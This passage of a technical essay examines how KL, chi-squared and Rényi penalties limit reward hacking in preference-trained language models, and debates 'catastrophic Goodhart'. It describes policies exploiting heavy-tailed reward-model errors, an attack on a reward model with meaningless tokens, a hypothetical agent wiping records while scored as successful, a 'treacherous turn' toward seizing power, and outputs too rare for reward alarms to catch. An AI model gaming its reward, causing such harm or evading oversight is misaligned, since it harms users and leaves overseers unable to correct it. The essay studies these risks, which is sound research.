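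Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents that act over many steps, where the choice of what the penalty compares mattered more. A penalty can compare the probabilities of actions in each situation, or how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The two are equivalent for a single reply from a language model but can differ greatly for a simulated insulin pump, because slightly smaller doses can add up to dangerous glucose levels.

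In that simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600. A KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, and a KL penalty on situations and actions together gave −48,900. Replacing KL with chi-squared in the second penalty raised the reward only to −47,600. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities, whichever f-divergence it uses, can guarantee an improvement in such settings.

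### Errors from too little preference data

A KL penalty can also be too weak when rewards are bounded and tails don't matter. Huang and colleagues study errors that arise because the preference data contains little information about rare replies. If a reward model has a mean squared error of ε² under π0, the same inequality as before shows that its average error under another policy is at most about ε√(1 + χ²), but KL divergence gives no comparable bound.

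In their example, π0 produces a safe reply, whose true reward is ½, half the time. Two rare replies each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One has a true reward of 1, while the other and all remaining replies have a true reward of 0. There is about a 14% chance that the data contains neither rare reply, in which case the reward model may swap their scores.

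Suppose this happens with n = 1,000. At β = 0.05, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of the overrated reply against a worthless one by e^20, or about 485 million, and the overrated reply gets 96% of the probability. Raising β lowers that share but also leaves more probability on the worthless common replies, so the safe reply never gets more than 94%. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the safe reply 99.6% and the overrated one about 0.3%. Huang and colleagues extend the example so that no β works well for the KL penalty.

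Their practical method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which infers each reward from the logarithm of w. A pure chi-squared penalty would break this step, because its optimal policy gives some outputs a probability of exactly zero. They therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which replaces ln w with w + ln w.

They tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline.

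| β | Passes over the data | KL and chi-squared | KL only (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, which uses the usual settings, the difference is within the noise. The modified method is much less sensitive to poor settings. This is partly expected, because adding a second penalty at the same β makes the total penalty stronger, and the resulting policies did stay closer to π0 in KL divergence. The table doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β would do as well over four passes.

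### Rényi budgets and Rényi penalties

For rewards with Weibull-type tails, Zhang and colleagues bound how much a policy can raise the expected reward with a given Rényi divergence. Suppose the reward, after subtracting its mean under π0, has a tail parameter θ and scale K. Their Theorem 5.2 states that for any order α above 1, the rise is at most

K × {2^(1/θ) [D_α(π‖π0) + c]^(1/θ) + 2}

where c depends only on α and θ. With θ = ½, the bound grows like the square of the divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is σ_U√(exp(D₂) − 1), which grows exponentially, so Theorem 5.2 is much tighter for large budgets. For small budgets Cauchy–Schwarz is better, because it goes to zero with the divergence and Theorem 5.2 does not.

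The theorem is useful when there is a budget. A fixed price per nat of Rényi divergence doesn't give the same protection. Consider the policy that samples from π0 and keeps only outputs with reward above t. Its ratio w is the same for every output it keeps, so its Rényi divergence is h(t) at every order, including infinite order. Its value under the penalized objective is therefore more than

t − βh(t)

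With a Rényi divergence penalty, the objective has no upper limit for any β if the reward is heavy-tailed, just as with a KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty with a fixed β does bound the objective, since σ_U√χ² − βχ² never exceeds σ_U²/(4β). The logarithm in the Rényi divergence removes this bound.

A Rényi penalty does penalize occasional exploitation much more than a KL penalty. Always producing a one-in-a-trillion output takes 27.6 nats under either divergence. Producing it once in a thousand attempts takes 0.02 nats of KL divergence but 13.8 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2.

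Zhang and colleagues nevertheless kept the penalty coefficient fixed at β = 1 when they tried Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 in their experiment with proxy scores raised to high powers. With these penalties, the score from the stronger reward model typically rose and leveled off, whereas under KL it had risen and then collapsed.

These results don't isolate the effect of the tail, because the power transform also changes the reward's scale relative to β. Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is also at least as large as KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty is at least as strong at the same β. A fair test would compare the penalties, each at its best β, or rescale the transformed rewards to their original spread.

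They saw the same pattern when they instead added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the rewards. But if the noise is redrawn each time the model scores a reply, no reply has a predictably large error, so the noise would make training less stable without changing the optimal policy.

Their last experiment used a reward model's existing errors instead of adding errors to the reward. They trained a policy to attack this model, which gives high scores to certain meaningless token sequences, and used a second reward model, which played no part in training, to measure true quality. Under a KL penalty, the second model's score rose and then fell while the attacked model's score kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the second model's score rose and approached a plateau. This is better evidence that the choice of penalty matters for real reward models, although β was again 1 for every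 penalty.

### The cost of stricter penalties

All of these divergences depend only on probabilities, so they penalize a rare brilliant output exactly as much as an equally rare exploit. The table shows how large each divergence is when a policy raises an outcome from a given base probability to ½, leaving all other relative probabilities unchanged.

| Base probability | KL, in nats | Rényi order 2, in nats | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
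|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 249 | 500 |
| 10^−6 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 10^−12 | 13.1 | 26.2 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^11 |

Suppose π0 solves a hard problem once in a trillion attempts, and training could make it succeed half the time. A KL limit of 13.1 nats permits this, but any chi-squared limit that keeps the expected error small rules it out. With a chi-squared limit of 10, the success rate could rise only to about three in a million.

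Strict penalties therefore work best when π0 is already capable and optimization only needs to shift probability among outputs that π0 produces fairly often. A limit loose enough to allow the one-in-a-trillion solution would also allow an equally unlikely exploit.

Many small changes can also add up to a large penalty. Suppose a reply contains 500 independent choices between two equally good words, and training shifts each from 50/50 to 60/40. The KL divergence adds up over the choices to 10 nats. For chi-squared divergence, 1 + χ² is 1.04 for each choice and multiplies over the choices, reaching 1.04^500, or about 330 million. A chi-squared limit on whole replies could therefore block a mild change of style as firmly as a serious exploit. Rényi divergence of order 2 adds up like KL and comes to 19.6 nats here.

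Chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate for a related reason. A few very large ratios can dominate the average. In the experiments on agents, Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating it and clipped the penalty to keep training stable. Both steps help in practice, but they reduce the influence of the large ratios that the theoretical guarantee depends on.

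Training in rounds and resetting the reference after each one allows larger improvements but weakens the guarantee. With a cap of 10 on the ratio in each round, twelve rounds can make a one-in-a-trillion output almost certain. The resets would be safer if people checked the policy and collected new preference data between rounds, because an exploit would become visible well before it dominated.

### Tempered tilting and worst-case rewards

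Some proposals from 2026 change the objective in other ways. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a multiple of ln π0(y) to the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π0(y)^a exp(bU(y))

where b plays the role of λ, and a = 1 gives the ordinary tilt. The weight is still exponential in the reward, so an exponent a above 1 makes unlikely outputs more expensive without removing the sensitivity to heavy tails. If a single output carries each extreme reward, tempering multiplies its surprisal by a, and a reward that grows faster than the surprisal still wins.

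Tempering has a larger effect on exploits that consist of many individually unlikely outputs. For a class of N equally likely strings, tempering raises the surprisal of the whole class from s to as + (a − 1) ln N. With a = 2 and 10^100 nonsense strings, this doubles s and adds 230 nats. Tempering also penalizes good answers that have many possible wordings.

Wang and colleagues rely mainly on calibration to reduce reward hacking. They draw several candidates for each of a small number of prompts, score them with the gold reward, and choose a and b to maximize the average gold reward. The chosen b can be negative if the proxy is worse than useless. They report greater robustness with no loss of performance on visual question answering and mathematics. Calibration can correct errors that appear among the sampled candidates, but it gives no information about errors too rare to appear there.

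*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation assumption. It trains the policy for the worst case among all rewards with the assumed correlation, instead of using one fixed proxy. In several environments, this gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

We can work out the worst case for a given policy when the proxy is known and the true utility could be anything with correlation ρ to it. Let D be the policy's chi-squared divergence, and let r be the rise in expected proxy reward, in standard deviations of U. The scaled V is ρ times the scaled U plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that has variance one and no correlation with U. The expected remainder under the new policy can be as low as −√(D − r²), so the lowest possible true gain is

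σ_V × [ρr − √((1 − ρ²)(D − r²))]

If w is linear in the reward, with no cutoff, then r² = D and the second term disappears. Every utility with correlation ρ to the proxy then gives the same gain, ρσ_V√D. Any other reweighting with the same divergence has a lower worst case. If the reward is light-tailed, an exponential tilt with small λ is nearly linear, so its worst case is close to the best possible for its divergence. As λ grows, the tilt becomes less linear, and its worst case depends more and more on outputs that contributed almost nothing to the correlation under π0.

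## Does zero true gain support claims of catastrophe?

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their May 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa used "catastrophic Goodhart" to describe cases where optimizing a proxy leaves true utility no higher than it would be without optimization. Kwa and colleagues kept the name for their paper. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this outcome should be called catastrophic.

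### What "catastrophic" means

One reader liked the mathematics but objected to the word "catastrophe", which they took to mean an outcome much worse than average, such as an AI system using up resources that people need. They didn't think ending up where you started was very bad. They also worried that a company like OpenAI might conclude that the worst case is no harm, and so see no reason to slow down.

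Thomas and Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a network that loses all its ability at one task after training on another. Such a network isn't much worse than random at the old task. They also argued that it is a bad outcome for a company if its alignment training produces a model no more aligned than the base model. They thought the reader was assuming that a random policy would be too incapable to do significant harm. If a superintelligent system followed the base distribution, it might irreversibly put the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

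The point about failed training is correct but limited. Suppose π0 gives a harmful reply 5% of the time. Any policy within 0.0003 nats of π0 gives one between 4.5% and 5.5% of the time, so a developer who relied on this training to remove such replies still has the problem. But π0 also usually follows instructions, and the new policy still does.

The point about superintelligence assumes that π0's own outputs would be disastrous. If so, deploying π0 without further training would be just as bad, and the theorem adds only that some high-scoring policies don't fix this. The tail of the reward error has no bearing on whether the assumption is true.

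The imagined company would also be mistaken, because Corollary 1 describes only one family of high-scoring policies, and a high-scoring policy can do worse than zero gain.

### How far a small divergence can move true utility

If V is standard normal, a policy within k nats of π0 can raise or lower expected V by at most √(2k), because the limit on gains also applies to −V. At 0.02 nats, the change is at most 0.2. For such a V, the theorem doesn't imply a benefit or a disaster.

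The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 can do even less damage. With a threshold of 10,000 and a Pareto reward of index 3, it raises the probability of a class of outputs from one in a trillion under π0 to one in a thousand. If V is standard normal, the worst trillionth of its distribution averages about −7.2. So even if every extreme reward fell on π0's worst outputs, expected V would drop by only 0.007.

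A claim of catastrophe therefore needs a further assumption about V, such as a heavy lower tail, which lets expected V fall a long way with almost no KL divergence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests why such a tail might matter in practice. If the proxy reward has a limited range and true utility doesn't, the error U − V can be huge only when V is hugely negative, so the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of V. The paper calls this discussion somewhat speculative.

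It does show that bounding the reward, one of the remedies Kwa and colleagues suggest, doesn't by itself bound the loss. A bounded reward does limit how much the tilt can favor any one output. If the rewards span a range of 1, the tilt multiplies an output's probability by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-trillion disaster stays rarer than one in 45 million. At β = 0.04 the limit is 72 billion, which would allow the same disaster up to 7% of the time.

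### A rare, very harmful output

Let the proxy reward again be Pareto with index 3, and let V be standard normal except on outputs with a proxy reward above 10,000, where V is −1,000,000. Those outputs might be commands from a software agent that wipe a company's records and backups but that the reward model scores as a perfectly finished task. The proxy reward exceeds V by more than a million on each of them.

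Under π0 these outputs appear once in a trillion attempts, so nobody would find them by sampling, and they lower expected V by 0.000001. The policy from Theorem 1 produces them once in a thousand attempts. The proxy reward rises by about 15, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, and expected V falls by 1,000.

The limit of 0.2 doesn't apply because V is no longer normal. V still can't go below some fixed level on the outputs that matter, and its lower tail is still light in the technical sense. But the general bound on the loss at 0.02 nats is now about 1,000, and this policy essentially reaches it. To rule out a large loss, we would have to know the worst values of V at surprisals that no sample covers.

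The harm comes entirely from our assumption about V on the extreme outputs. Only that assumption changes in the table, while the policy, proxy gain and divergence stay the same.

| V on outputs scoring above 10,000 | Change in expected V |
|---|---|
| Independent of the error | +0.0000003 |
| −100 | −0.1 |
| −1,000,000 | −1,000 |
| +1,000,000 | +1,000 |

The row with −100 raises a different worry. An average loss of 0.1 would be easy to miss or dismiss, but a million replies from this policy would include about a thousand of the harmful ones, while a million replies from π0 would have a one-in-a-million chance of including any. Someone who cares mainly about whether such outputs happen at all could reasonably call this a catastrophe. The theorems are about expected V, so they don't address this judgment about rare worst cases.

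### Are large errors independent of value?

Thomas and Kwa explained to their critic that they hadn't studied cases where true utility, V, goes to minus infinity because V can't even fall below the base level when errors are independent. This holds for any method that favors outputs with higher scores. An output with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach a given score, so favoring high scores raises V or leaves it unchanged. But a policy that doesn't consistently favor higher scores can lower V and still reach any proxy reward through rare heavy-tailed errors.

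A reviewer of the essay found it implausible that a proxy's errors would behave like independent noise. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and the usual worry about Goodhart's law is that the proxy stops working elsewhere. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. Similarly, an expert can normally judge an alignment proposal accurately, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Leo Gao, the first author of the scaling-law experiments with gold reward models, commented that dependence seemed a much more likely cause of catastrophic Goodhart than independent, heavy-tailed errors.

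The comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* include a defense of the assumption that error is independent of quality. The argument is that some properties of a plan, such as including a solution to a real safety problem, raise its rating because they make the plan good, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise it for no good reason. An extreme error would come from something like tricking the rater into typing a very large number, which needn't affect the plan's quality much either way. According to the same defense, independence is still a toy assumption and probably false in real life.

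I find the objection stronger than the defense for extreme errors in particular.

A plan that tricks its rater already involves something the rater wouldn't want. In a later discussion in May 2024, the same side of the argument moved toward this view. It expected real errors to be heavy-tailed and not independent of utility, so the result would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high errors are. It doubted that a random outcome that people overrate by 10 trillion points would be especially good.

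As we saw earlier, light-tailed errors that are unbiased at every level of quality can eliminate the true gain if their size depends on V. They can also push true utility below its base level, which the essay sets as an exercise. A small example shows how. Let half of π0's outputs have V = 1, all scored correctly. The other half have V = −1, and 1% of these get an error of +4 or −4 with equal probability. The errors average zero at both levels of V, and the correlation between U and V is 0.96. But the highest-scoring outputs are all bad ones with an error of +4. Under the exponential tilt, expected V rises from 0 to 0.71 at β = 1, then falls to −0.34 at β = 1/3 and −0.87 at β = 1/4.

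Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. They prove this for jointly Gaussian variables where V has the larger variance. The conclusion doesn't hold for light tails in general. It fails in the example above, where the error is bounded and has a variance of only 0.08, compared with 1 for V.

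In their heavy-tailed example, selection drives V to its minimum. They call this "strong" Goodhart, whereas in "weak" Goodhart expected V only stays below its maximum. With a Pareto error of index 3, expected V is about a millionth among outputs that score above 100. But V has a minimum of zero and a mean of 1 under π0 in this example, so optimization can lower expected V by at most one standard deviation. The dependence between V and the error determines whether expected V rises or falls, and the minimum of V limits how far it can fall.

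In the worst-case example in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, expected V goes to minus infinity as the selection threshold rises. The example assumes that −V is exponentially distributed and that the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but a power-law tail that is slightly heavier where V is lower. Expected V falls very slowly. For errors of about unit size, a rough calculation puts it near −5 at a threshold of a trillion, compared with −1 under π0, and selecting outputs that extreme takes more than 80 nats.

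### A model where the proxy does active harm

Thomas and Kwa said earlier work had already formalized how optimizing one goal can damage another, a problem they considered more important overall than the one they studied. That work includes a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth explains that paper's model and examines when it implies harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a state of the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility increases with every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. They prove that if optimization converges to a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the resources still going to those features could be used to raise the proxy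 further.

In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither feature is negative. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility ends at about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the starting state is x = y = 3, but a slight rise from 4 if it is x = y = 2, even though beauty (y) has gone to zero.

The possible harm depends on how low the neglected feature can go. If we lower the limit on y from 0 to −10, the maximum of x rises only from 4.25 to 4.32, but true utility drops to −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which true utility can end up below any given level if the lower limit of some neglected feature is low enough. Neth objects that the actual limits may not be that low, and that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value.

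This model supports claims of active harm much better than zero true gain does, because it builds in the trade-off between the proxy and everything else. But it has no base policy or KL penalty, so to apply it to KL-regularized training, we would still need to know how surprising the harmful states are under π0 and how much extra reward they bring.

### Deliberate betrayal and the chance of noticing

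The policies in Theorem 1 behave almost exactly like π0 but very occasionally do something extreme, which resembles a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with goals of its own behaves well until it sees a chance to seize power. When Kwa and colleagues first posted their results online in May 2024, they argued that the two are very different. A system planning a coup has the wrong goals, understands its situation and tries to maximize its chance of success, and catastrophic Goodhart requires none of these. In the example above, the policy does something extreme in one of every thousand outputs because that frequency gives a high average reward for little KL divergence, not because it is the best rate for attempting a coup.

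The same post originally said that someone who sees only the policy's actions might find it impossible to tell it apart from π0. A reader pointed out that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme outputs for the policy to learn to produce them. If such rare outputs had rewards high enough to change the policy, they should be trivial to catch as outliers. The criticism was accepted, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult".

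Outputs with frequency p must score about c/p above the rest to raise the average reward by c. An exploit that appears once in a million outputs must therefore score about a million above the rest to raise the average by 1. It takes roughly three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing such an output, but a simple alarm on recorded rewards would then detect it. The alarm works less well when the reward is bounded, because a disastrous output with a top score has the same recorded reward as an excellent one.

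The reader allowed for one exception. A model might learn to maximize whatever its reward signal is, work out the reward function, and go straight to an extreme output it never produced in training. The reader considered this a much more specific and speculative story. The reply was that future training methods might be better at producing models that pursue reward in new situations, and might also be too opaque for people to see the outliers (for instance, if an agent simulated situations internally), though there was no particular sign of the field going in this direction.
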